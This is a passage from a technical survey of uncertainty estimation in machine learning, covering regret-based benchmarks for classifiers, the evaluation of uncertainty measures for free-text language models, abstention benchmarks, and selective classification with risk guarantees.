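If a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates were both good, some weighted sum of them would give the right order for every λ. The Pareto gap measures how far a method is from this. The researcher computes the coverage, risk and regret that the true A and E achieve for 51 values of λ and every threshold. She does the same for weighted sums of the method's two estimates, trying 361 combinations of weights. She then measures the distance from each optimal point to the nearest point the method can reach, counting only the quantities on which the method is worse, and averages these distances.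 The gap is 0 for a method that reaches every optimal point and 1 for a random order. She chooses the weights on the test set, so the gap is for the best possible weights and would be larger in a deployed system.

### Five tasks, five sets of inputs

Paplhám and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional problem in which everything is known, to show how the ideal scores differ. The model predicts a number from an input between 0.01 and 1. Near the left end, the true function oscillates quickly and has little noise. Around 0.4, the density of training data is only 2% of what it would otherwise be. Towards the right end, the noise is large. They fitted a ridge regression to 50 training points, computed the ideal score for each task exactly, and marked the 20% of inputs that each score would reject or select.

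The ideal score for ordinary rejection picked the noisy region. The ideal score for regret picked places where the prediction was far from the true function, and the ideal detection score picked places with little training data. The other two scores, both for active learning, also picked different inputs. One measures how much information a new label would give about the model's parameters, and the other measures how much the label would reduce the error over all inputs.

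Overlap is the number of inputs that two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. It was 0.26 between rejection and regret and at most 0.01 between rejection and any other task. No other pair exceeded 0.35, so a score that is perfect for one of the five tasks would still fail the tests for the others. The disagreement didn't come from using the wrong kind of model, because the fitted model could represent the true function.

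### How fourteen methods rank

Paplhám and colleagues then ran the tests on real networks. They compared fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks, on CIFAR-10H, the eight real datasets of DCIC, and APPA-REAL. They evaluated each method's epistemic estimate, ranked the methods on each test, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC (median) | APPA-REAL |
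|---|---|---|---|
| Regret and near detection | 0.18 | – | 0.64 |
| Regret and far detection | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Regret and ordinary rejection | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Near and far detection | 0.92 | – | 0.74 |
| Regret with two different training seeds | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The DCIC column leaves out three datasets on which the regret ranking changed too much between seeds to be informative. One is QualityMRI, the only medical scan dataset, where the correlation between seeds was 0.02. DCIC has no near set because the unfamiliar images for each dataset come from the other DCIC datasets.

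With fourteen methods, a correlation below about 0.53 can't be distinguished from 0 at the 5% level, so the results don't show that detection and regret are unrelated. On APPA-REAL they are moderately related. But noise in the rankings can't fully explain the disagreement, because regret rankings are stable across seeds and the rankings for near and far detection agree. The ideal detection score ignores labels, so there was no strong reason to expect the detection and regret rankings to match.

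The near set for APPA-REAL consists of drawings, dolls and animals that face-detection software mistook for human faces, so they have no age to estimate. The fourteen methods reached AUROCs of 0.480 to 0.675 on it. A simple classifier trained on the same network features reached 0.983, but it also separated APPA-REAL from ordinary face photographs in the same web collection with an AUROC of 0.936. Much of its success must therefore have come from differences in image style.

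The table shows four of the methods on CIFAR-10H, with their rank among the fourteen in brackets. DDU scores an input by how rare its features are in the training data. SWAG samples networks from a distribution fitted to weights saved during extra training. The active learning column gives the average accuracy of the retrained networks, and the regret columns use log loss.

| Method | Accuracy | Far detection, AUROC | Active learning | Regret area (nats) | Normalised regret area |
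|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDU | 95.2% (2) | 0.935 (1) | 0.673 (13) | 0.156 (4) | 0.438 (5) |
| Deep ensemble | 95.9% (1) | 0.929 (2) | 0.831 (1) | 0.136 (3) | 0.478 (8) |
| Evidential network | 90.3% (12) | 0.891 (6) | 0.807 (3) | 0.814 (14) | 0.153 (1) |
| SWAG | 90.0% (13) | 0.836 (12) | 0.798 (4) | 0.112 (1) | 0.246 (2) |

DDU is the best detector and SWAG one of the worst, but SWAG is far better at finding avoidable error. The contrast is sharper on DCIC with networks trained on the vote shares, where DDU had the highest average AUROC for detection (0.921) but ranked fourteenth of fifteen on regret.

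The evidential network has the best normalised area and the worst raw one. Its score ranks inputs well by its own regret, but its predictions are so far from the votes that the ranking hardly helps. The deep ensemble's average regret over all inputs is at most 0.136/0.478, or about 0.28 nats. Accepting the ensemble's predictions at random would therefore give about a third of the regret of following the evidential network's score. Normalising is meant to separate the measure from the predictor, but a paper that reports only the normalised area could recommend a method that predicts poorly. Evidential networks also fell from first place to thirteenth when the researchers switched from log to Brier regret.

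Replacing selective regret with its generalised form, as in AUGRC, hardly changed the rankings except for Brier regret on CIFAR-10H, where the two rankings had a correlation of 0.56.

#### Why true regret is a poor guide to labelling

Active learning can rank a standard uncertainty score above the true regret, even though new labels are supposed to remove avoidable error. Paplhám and colleagues could choose which images to label next by their true regret because DCIC and APPA-REAL have vote shares for the training images as well. On the seven DCIC datasets they could use, choosing by a standard score from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, worked better than choosing by true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons. With one label per image, choosing by true regret was worse than choosing at random on six of the seven datasets, in every training run. On APPA-REAL, choosing by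 true regret was better than random for all fourteen methods, but for ten of them one of the method's own scores was better still.

This is because a label is useful when it improves the model's predictions on other inputs. A strange photograph may have high regret, but labelling it helps little if nothing else looks like it. The accuracy of the retrained networks is also only weakly related to how well a method orders regret. Among 31 ways of choosing which images to label for the same network on CIFAR-10, the ranking by active learning had a correlation of 0.76 with the average log regret of the retrained networks and only 0.17 with how well their epistemic scores ordered that regret.

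Hofman and colleagues found that the zero-one epistemic score was consistently best for active learning. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Paplhám and colleagues, it beat the log version for seven of the nine methods that have separate zero-one and log versions, but never by more than 0.018. Most of the differences were no larger than the usual variation between seeds.

### Why rejection and regret usually agree

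The high correlation between rejection and regret comes mostly from the data, so it is weak evidence that rejection, which needs only one label per input, can replace a test of regret. When all labellers agree on an image, its Bayes risk is 0 and its regret is the entire expected loss, so the two tests treat it identically. Labellers agree unanimously on more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H. On that dataset, 69% of the average expected log loss was regret, and the true expected loss and the true regret ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

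The tests rank methods differently when a model's predictions get close to the vote shares, because most of the remaining loss is then unavoidable. On DCIC, training on vote shares instead of majority labels lowered the median share of regret in the expected loss from 59% to 37%, and the correlation between regret and expected loss from 0.95 to 0.76. On Treeversity#6, a dataset of tree photographs, regret was only 23% of the loss. Rankings of methods by rejection and by regret had a correlation of only 0.25 there, although regret rankings from different seeds still correlated at 0.82. A good rejection result is therefore decent evidence about avoidable error when labels are mostly clear and the model is far from perfect, but it becomes weaker evidence as the model improves.

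The same overlap makes it hard to test whether a method separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues report that Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of common methods, and took this as a sign that both estimates measure the same thing. But the true components can be correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between Bayes risk and regret was 0.87, because the networks made most of their avoidable errors on images that people also found difficult. The evidential network's two estimates had a correlation of 0.999, yet its Pareto gap of 0.06 was the smallest of all the methods.

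More worryingly, the aleatoric estimate often detects regret better than the epistemic one. Under log loss on CIFAR-10H, it had the lower normalised regret area for 13 of the 14 methods, though only by 0.001 for the evidential network. For the deep ensemble, the area was 0.450 with the aleatoric estimate and 0.478 with the epistemic one. The gap was much larger under zero-one loss. For a Laplace approximation, which puts a probability distribution over the weights of the last layer, the aleatoric estimate scored 0.103 and the epistemic one 0.969, which is almost random. Most inputs are tied at 0 on the zero-one epistemic score because the sampled networks usually favour the same label.

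Combining the estimates didn't help much either. Separate estimates had the most room to help on Treeversity#6 and Pig, the two DCIC datasets where expected loss and regret clearly differ. Even there, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates had a Pareto gap only 9% and 4% smaller, respectively, than that of its best single estimate, leaving median gaps of 0.28 and 0.40.

### Other benchmarks and the evidential methods

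In an earlier comparison, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested nineteen methods on detection, rejection, calibration and label noise estimation, and concluded that different estimators specialise in different tasks. The *probly* benchmark covers rejection, detection and active learning, and includes credal sets and calibration methods alongside second-order distributions. Neither comparison measured regret.

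On ImageNet, *probly* found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive at rejection. The methods that beat it included both credal sets and second-order distributions, so the representation seemed to matter less than how the ensemble was built. In far out-of-distribution detection, deep ensembles and the relative-likelihood credal method clearly outperformed the single network. In active learning on two tabular datasets, no method beat an ordinary network that chose the inputs whose two most likely labels had the closest probabilities, and most did not beat random choice. Total uncertainty scores consistently did better there than epistemic ones.

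The ensembles did win on CIFAR-10, but mainly because they were better predictors. Even when the examples to label were chosen at random, they matched the single network with its best selection rule.

In *probly*, two evidential methods were consistently worse than the single network at rejection and among the worst methods at far detection. These were PostNet, which estimates how much training data lies near an input, and evidential deep learning, which is the evidential network in the table above. The evidential network nevertheless came first for ordering regret, even though Paplhám and colleagues used the *probly* implementations. The results may differ because *probly* reports the raw area under the accuracy–rejection curve, which includes the classifier's accuracy, and the evidential network was one of the least accurate on CIFAR-10. The datasets also differ, since ImageNet has a hundred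 times as many classes as CIFAR-10.

The evidential network's results also depend on the training labels. It had the best normalised log regret on seven of the eight DCIC datasets when trained on majority labels, but on none of them when trained on vote shares, where it came sixth of fifteen on average. Its good results reflect how well it ranks its own errors, so they are no reason to expect good predictions from it.

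### How far to trust the reference

The regret test treats the votes as p*, so all the problems of human labels apply to it. Because of sampling error, even a perfect model diverges from the votes of a few labellers on an ambiguous photograph, such as the earlier one with an 80–20 split. Its measured regret is then above 0 although its true regret is 0. On a photograph that nobody finds ambiguous, both are 0. The false regret is therefore concentrated on ambiguous inputs, and a purely aleatoric score would seem good at finding avoidable error.

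With the 50 or so labellers of CIFAR-10H, the false regret on the 80–20 photograph is only about 0.01 nats. The networks' real regret there is many times larger, so sampling error can't explain why aleatoric scores did so well on that dataset. Sampling error matters more when there are few labellers and the model is good. On QualityMRI, regret was only 5% of the expected loss for networks trained on the vote shares. Sampling error may partly explain the unstable rankings there, although the dataset is also very small.

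Regret is also broader than some definitions of epistemic uncertainty because it compares the network's prediction with the best possible one, whether or not the network could ever produce it. It therefore includes errors from too little data, from training that stopped short of the best weights, and from a model too simple for the task. Paplhám and colleagues call the total "operational epistemic uncertainty" and do not try to separate the parts, but they showed that much of it shrinks with more data. A network's average log regret on CIFAR-10H fell from 2.19 nats with 2,000 training labels to 0.59 with 10,000. It was 0.34 for a network trained on 45,000 labels with a different training schedule.

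Whether the broad definition is a fault depends on the question. A user who accepts a bad prediction suffers the same loss whatever caused it. But someone who wants to know whether more labels would help could be misled, since they won't remove error that comes from the model being too simple.

### Known processes

Researchers can measure these parts separately with synthetic data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, used a one-dimensional problem similar to the one above, with a known function and known noise. The function was hard to learn on the left side of the input range, where the data had almost no noise, and simple on the right, where the data were noisy. A good method should report high epistemic uncertainty on the left and high aleatoric uncertainty on the right.

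The experiment used a deep ensemble in which each network predicts a mean and a variance. On the left, the networks were too heavily regularised to follow the function, so their predictions were systematically wrong. The ensemble's epistemic estimate was low there, and its aleatoric estimate was far above the real noise. A network learns its variance from the squared differences between its predictions and the labels, which include its own errors as well as the noise. Suppose every member's prediction is off by 0.5 in the same direction and the noise has a variance of 0.01. Each member then learns a variance of about 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate is therefore about 0.26, and its epistemic estimate is 0 because its members agree. The true values are 0.01 for the noise and 0.25 for the regret.

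Something similar may happen in classification. A network that has not learned a class well may give flat probabilities, which raises its aleatoric score even though the image is clear to people. That would help explain why aleatoric scores ranked images by regret so well on CIFAR-10H, although nobody has tested this explanation there.

With a known process, researchers can also draw as many new training sets as they like, retrain the model on each, and measure how much its predictions vary and how far their average is from the truth. Real benchmarks usually have just one training set. The members of a standard deep ensemble all learn from the same data, so their disagreement reflects differences in starting weights and example order, and doesn't show how the predictions would change with another sample of data. Jiménez and colleagues argue that existing methods each capture only some of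 this variation and none of the systematic error. They conclude that epistemic estimates are safe to use in high-stakes decisions only if users fully understand these limits.

Synthetic tests have an exact reference, but the researcher chooses the function, the noise and where data are scarce. In the example of Jiménez and colleagues, the regularisation was strong enough to cause a large shared error, and a differently tuned network might make a smaller one. The 13 tables of Wizgall and colleagues are closer to practice because their inputs are real, but their targets are still artificial. Vote shares come from real labels on real images, but they only approximate p*. Finding avoidable error on both kinds of data is a harder test than finding it on either alone, and no method yet finds it reliably on the available datasets with repeated labels.

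## Running the tests on language models that answer in free text

Unlike a classifier, a language model that answers in free text has no fixed list of answers over which to compute an entropy. It gives a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to each complete string, but it can write the same answer in different ways. Asked for the capital of France, it may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Marking the answers is also harder, because a correct answer may not match the reference answer word for word.

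### Sampling, grouping and scoring

Semantic entropy is the best-known way to handle different wordings of the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in *Nature* in 2024 to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The model answers the same question several times. A second model, trained to recognise when one sentence implies another, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the distribution of answers across the groups.

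Suppose a language model answers "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital of France is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once in ten samples. If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.280 nats. Grouping all nine Paris answers together lowers it to 0.325. But the score depends on the grouping model. If that model failed to match "Paris" with the full sentences, the groups would have four, five and one members, and the entropy would be 0.943.

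To test the score, researchers need an answer to grade. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) follows common practice by drawing ten samples at temperature 1.0 for the score and one more at 0.1 as the model's best answer. Researchers compare this answer with the reference and label it right or wrong. They can then compute the error-detection AUROC or the AUARC, as for a classifier. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) describes both metrics as standard.

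The same procedure works for other measures. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and perplexity averages them on a log scale. P(True) is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. Verbalised confidence is a number the model states in words.

### How the correctness label changes the result

Older studies often label answers by matching strings. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then takes the harmonic mean of the fraction of each text that the sequence covers. A common rule accepts answers that score above 0.3. This rule rejects "The capital of France is Paris" when the reference is "Paris", because only one of the answer's six words matches and the score is 0.286. It also accepts the wrong date "12 May 1973", which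 scores 0.667 against the reference "12 May 1937".

Most recent studies use another language model to judge the answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) asks the judge only whether the answer matches the reference, not whether the judge considers it correct.

Changing a few labels can reverse the ranking of two measures. In this example, a string match wrongly marks as incorrect two long answers that a careful judge accepts. The last two columns rank the answers from most certain (1) to least certain (8).

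| Answer | Length | String match | Careful judge | Place, measure A | Place, measure B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | right | right | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | short | right | right | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | short | right | right | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | long | wrong | right | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | long | wrong | right | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | short | wrong | wrong | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | short | wrong | wrong | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | long | wrong | wrong | 8 | 8 |

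Both sets of labels give 15 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With string matching, measure A orders 11 pairs correctly and measure B orders 14, so their AUROCs are 0.73 and 0.93. With the careful judge, A orders 14 correctly and B only 10, so their AUROCs are 0.93 and 0.67. Measure B gives long answers high uncertainty and string matching marks those answers wrong, which inflates B's AUROC.

The method used to label answers as correct can change which uncertainty measure scores higher. *The Illusion of Progress* tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions that people had typed into Google. With ROUGE-L labels, perplexity had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, 0.852 against 0.836. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, perplexity fell to 0.584 and semantic entropy to 0.729. The paper reports perplexity's fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Relative to the starting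 score, the fall is 31%. String matching doesn't always produce higher scores than a judge. For a Llama model on trivia questions, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.733 with ROUGE-L to 0.789 with the judge.

Three people also labelled 200 of the Mistral answers. The judge's agreement score with them was 0.723, compared with 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The researchers had chosen these answers to include many on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed, so the gap on ordinary answers is probably smaller.

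#### Random and systematic mistakes

A judge can also be wrong, and the effect depends on the kind of mistake. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, consider a judge that flips each label at random with probability p. An AUROC of A then becomes

A · (1 − 2p) + p

With 10% of correctness labels flipped, AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.80 become 0.78 and 0.74, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. These figures assume that half of the answers are wrong. If only one answer in ten is wrong, the same flip rate lowers 0.85 to about 0.67, because half of the answers labelled wrong are then correct.

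A judge's systematic mistakes can change the ranking of uncertainty measures. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that the AUROC is biased whenever a judge's mistakes are correlated with the uncertainty score. It warns that this can happen if the same language model produces the score and judges the answers. A measure trained on judged answers has a similar problem if the test labels come from the same judge. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* therefore uses a Qwen model to label its training set and a Llama model to label its test set.

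Researchers can also make an uncertainty measure look better by choosing the labelling method that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues took 14 uncertainty scores and counted how often each ranked in the top three, first using the average of several judges and then using whichever labelling method favoured that score most. The probability of an answer's least likely token went from ranking in the top three in 12.5% of comparisons to 50%, and perplexity went from 12.5% to 44%. Researchers who introduce a new measure should therefore choose their labelling method before seeing the results.

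With a single judge, the standard deviation of an AUROC estimate reached 0.04, about as large as many differences between published methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging the AUROC over several judges and prompts. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Averaging reduces random variation but not mistakes that all the judges share. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that even a majority vote does not guarantee a reliable label for a single answer. They propose a risk score for finding answers on which the judges agree but may be wrong.

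The calculation can also include the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does this when estimating how often a model is right, and notes that most evaluations treat a judge's output as the truth. A simpler check, which Santilli and colleagues recommend for every new task, is to compare the judge's labels with human labels on a few hundred answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest tasks that need no judge, such as writing code that unit tests can check.

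### Bias from answer length

Answer length is the best-documented source of bias shared by uncertainty scores and correctness labels. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has one of 0.12. The longer answer looks far less certain, although its tokens are just as probable. Labels based on ROUGE-L also penalise long answers, as the Paris example shows.

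Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling answers across four datasets, four models and eight uncertainty measures. They also had four people label each of 450 answers, and labels from another language model agreed best with the people's. As a control, the researchers used answer length as an uncertainty score. Length did nearly as well as real measures when the labels came from string matching, but ranked last when a language model judged the answers.

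The evidence on length is somewhat mixed. *The Illusion of Progress*, which also favors using a model as the judge, reports that the mean and standard deviation of answer length often match or beat semantic entropy. The two studies used different length scores and models, so their results may both be correct. Length takes almost no computation, so any new measure should have to beat it.

Dividing an uncertainty score by the number of tokens doesn't remove its length bias. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how scores changed with length when Llama 3.1 8B did translation, summarisation and arithmetic. Uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, while perplexity and average token entropy, which are meant to correct for length, fell. To remove the trend, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length and subtract the predicted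 score from the actual one.

Suppose the fitted line is 0.5 + 0.2 · L for an answer of L tokens. A 10-token answer with a score of 3.0 is 0.5 above the line, and a 30-token answer with a score of 6.0 is 0.5 below it. After the correction, the shorter answer is rated more uncertain.

However, length sometimes does predict errors. In the arithmetic problems, longer solutions were wrong more often, probably because the problems were harder. Removing the whole length trend would discard that information, so Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line for how quality changes with length and add that part back. This requires labelled examples.

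### Questions with several right answers

Most benchmark questions have one right answer, so aleatoric uncertainty is zero and all of the expected loss is regret, as with the images on which all labellers agree. A measure that cannot tell aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty can still score very well on these questions.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested uncertainty measures on questions with several right answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers to each question from how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, rather than by asking people. They used an entailment model to check that the passages stated the fact. For a question asking for one princess in *Frozen*, they counted Elsa 188 times and Anna 91 times, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 468 questions from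 the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and used TriviaQA for questions with a single answer.

They sampled 30 answers per question from three models, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions, and grouped the answers by meaning. They defined true epistemic uncertainty as the divergence of the model's distribution over these groups from the Wikipedia distribution. The table shows the probability that a measure correctly ranks two questions by this divergence, so random guessing would score 0.5. Each range covers either the six models or two ensembles, one combining the three base models and the other the three tuned models.

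| Measure | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA, several answers | AmbigQA, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Small network trained on the model's activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information of an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

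The ensemble's mutual information is supposed to capture only epistemic uncertainty. It was the most consistent measure on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA.

The *Frozen* question shows why. A model that answers Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33% of the time matches the reference exactly, so its regret is 0, but its semantic entropy is 0.63. A model that answers Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% has an entropy of only 0.06 but a regret of 0.89, so semantic entropy ranks the two in the wrong order. If only Elsa were right, the regret would be minus the logarithm of her probability, or 0.40 for the first model and 0.01 for the second, and semantic entropy would rank them correctly. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any predicted distribution over K possible answers, one true distribution makes the regret 0 and another makes it at least ln K, so no formula that uses only the prediction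 can tell these cases apart.

The problem was worse for larger models. On MAQA, semantic entropy scored 0.69 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with one billion parameters, and 0.52 for the largest, with 27 billion. Small models often lack the knowledge to give any of the right answers, and the variation in their answers reflects that. A large model's answers more often vary because several are right. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher for the largest model (0.93) than for the smallest (0.78).

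The study's weak point is its use of Wikipedia counts as the reference. These counts show how often people write about a fact, and there is no proof that an ideal model would give answers in those proportions. Tomov and colleagues got similar results when they counted in two other text collections. But the test rates a model that always says Elsa as having high epistemic uncertainty, even though that answer is correct for a user who asks for one princess. The results show that the measures fail to estimate regret on such questions, but they don't show that the measures fail to find wrong answers.

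Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested directly how well uncertainty measures detect wrong answers. They rewrote 539 MAQA questions in three forms. The first has a single right answer, and the second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much information that the only right response is to ask what the user means. GPT-5 judged the answers of five models. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (higher is better), averaged over the models.

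| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse on questions with several right answers and on unclear questions. When several answers are right, the probability spreads over them. With four equally likely right answers, each has a probability of 0.25, so sequence-based uncertainty is ln 4, or 1.39, even if the model never gives a wrong answer. On unclear questions, the models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and often answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than on the questions they got wrong.

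A system could respond to the first effect by offering several answers and to the second by asking a question, but a single score doesn't show which effect is present. As in joint tests with unfamiliar inputs, the result for unclear questions also depends on their share of the test set, which was half here.

The labels matter even more on ambiguous questions. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) compared automatic and manual labels on such questions and found that the labelling method could strongly affect the AUROC. If a reference lists only one of three correct answers, the other two are marked wrong, and a measure can then score well by giving high uncertainty to correct answers.

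### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, semantic entropy is 0, just as it is for ten right answers. Ensembles have the same problem when every member gives the same wrong answer, but it can be worse here because all ten samples come from one network, while the members of an ensemble are trained separately.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper, *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, that the main measures sort a model's answers into clusters and report how tight the clusters are, which doesn't show whether the largest cluster is right. Semantic entropy clusters the answers explicitly, and graph-based measures estimate the number of distinct meanings from the similarities between answers. Their case for P(True) is weaker, since it uses a single answer. They call it clustering because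 confident and unconfident answers form separate groups in the model's internal states, but this would be true of any score that the model computes well. They exclude ensembles, single-token entropies and classifiers trained on correctness labels from the claim.

They also show that the measures disagree about which questions are uncertain. For one model and one dataset, they compared the 10% of questions that each measure ranked as most uncertain. Of the questions selected by semantic entropy or P(True), only 8% were selected by both, compared with about 5% for two random selections.

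Chen, Da and colleagues answer several objections. One is that an uncertainty measure should reflect the model's belief, so high confidence in a false belief is a fault in the model, not the measure. They reply that such a measure is no use as a safeguard, and that researchers already test measures against correctness. Another is that consistency is a good enough substitute for correctness because the AUROCs are high. They reply that easy cases dominate the AUROC, while the errors a model repeats are the dangerous ones. A third is that larger models will solve the problem. They reply that training on human preferences can make a model sound sure whether or not it is right.

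Tomov and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Instruction tuning often made the sampled answers nearly identical, and semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen. But it rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama.

Their theory also explains why clustering works as well as it does. Suppose a model puts at least 95% of its probability on one answer for 60% of the questions, and its average log loss over all questions is 0.5 nats. Each confident wrong answer has a loss of at least 3.0 nats (−ln 0.05), so at most 28% of the confident answers can be wrong. The lower the average loss, the stronger the evidence that a consistent answer is correct. But this limit applies to the whole set of questions and doesn't help identify which confident answers are wrong.

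Chen, Da and colleagues propose a stricter test, which counts how many errors a measure catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of the right answers. This test doesn't suit their purpose, because a measure with so few false alarms flags only the most uncertain answers, while repeated errors are among the most certain. The error rate among the most certain tenth of the answers measures the danger more directly. Their suggestion to report results over a range of sampling temperatures is more useful, because near temperature 0 all samples are the same and every sampling-based score does no better than guessing.

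### Benchmarks that let the model decline

A language model can also say that it doesn't know. Abstention benchmarks test this with questions that have no good answer, such as those that have a false premise or leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets. Training models to reason step by step made abstention 24% worse on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were hardly better. A carefully written system prompt helped but did not solve the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

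In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) also ask models why they decline to answer. For each of more than 3,500 questions, a model must answer, say that the question is flawed ("data uncertain"), or say that the answer is beyond its own ability ("model uncertain"). They score the two kinds of refusal separately with F1, which combines how many of the relevant cases the model finds with how often its label is right. On questions that need factual knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 for recognising flawed questions and 29.0 for recognising its own limits. On mathematical problems, the reasoning version of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version, 80.0% against 78.9%, but its score for recognising its limits fell from 84.8 to 0 because it did not attribute its failures to itself.

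These scores are hard to compare between models because each model has its own test set. The "model uncertain" cases are the answerable questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Flash solved 89.8% of the mathematical problems and GPT-4o 38.1%, so Gemini's failures are fewer and probably harder to recognise. The same problem arises when comparing the AUROCs of two classifiers that make different errors. The 18 models in the study are older than the strongest current ones, so the results may not apply to those.

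A model that declines questions but gives no confidence score has only one point on the risk–coverage curve, because its answers can't be sorted by confidence. Researchers can get the rest of the curve by also asking the model for a score, but they then have to test that score separately on answerable, ambiguous and flawed questions.

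## From a good ranking to a decision to abstain or defer

An accuracy–rejection curve gives the accuracy at every possible rejection rate, but a system in use has to run at one of them. Choosing a threshold on the uncertainty score requires deciding how bad a rejection is compared with an error, which the curve doesn't show. Someone must also handle the rejected cases, and the curve leaves out any mistakes they make.

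For the ten predictions with errors at places 3, 8 and 10, the best number of inputs to reject depends on the cost of a rejection. Condessa and colleagues set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a rejection at ρ, a number between 0 and 1. Rejecting one input leaves two errors, for a total cost of 2 + ρ. Rejecting three leaves one error and costs 1 + 3ρ, and rejecting eight leaves none and costs 8ρ. The total cost is lowest with one rejection if ρ is above 0.5, three if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and eight if it is below 0.2. Whatever the value of ρ, if two systems reject equally many inputs, the one that accepts fewer errors is better, and if they accept equally many errors, the one that rejects fewer inputs is better.

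It is often hard to say how much worse an error is than an abstention. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Setting a target for coverage or risk is usually easier. The threshold for a target coverage can be set without labels. If a clinic's radiologists have time for 20% of the scans, the clinic can set the threshold at the uncertainty score that 20% of recent scans exceed. A target risk requires labelled data, and a small sample can easily give a misleading estimate of the risk.

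### Guaranteeing a maximum risk

Suppose the clinic wants at most 1% of the accepted readings to be wrong. It collects labelled scans that were not used in training. Of these, 100 pass a certain threshold, and the model reads all 100 correctly. This is weak evidence that the threshold meets the target, because a system with a true error rate of 3% on accepted scans would also make no errors on 100 of them about 5% of the time.

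Geifman and El-Yaniv turn this reasoning into a guarantee. Let m be the number of accepted held-out cases and δ the chance of a false claim that the user will tolerate. If there are no errors among the m cases, the clinic can claim that the risk is at most b, where

(1 − b)^m = δ

With δ = 0.05 and no errors, it takes 299 cases to bring b down to 1%. If there are errors, b is the risk at which the probability of seeing that many or fewer is δ.

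| Errors among the accepted cases | Accepted cases needed to claim at most 1% risk with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

Three errors in 773 cases is an error rate of 0.39%, so the observed rate has to be well below the rate the clinic wants to claim.

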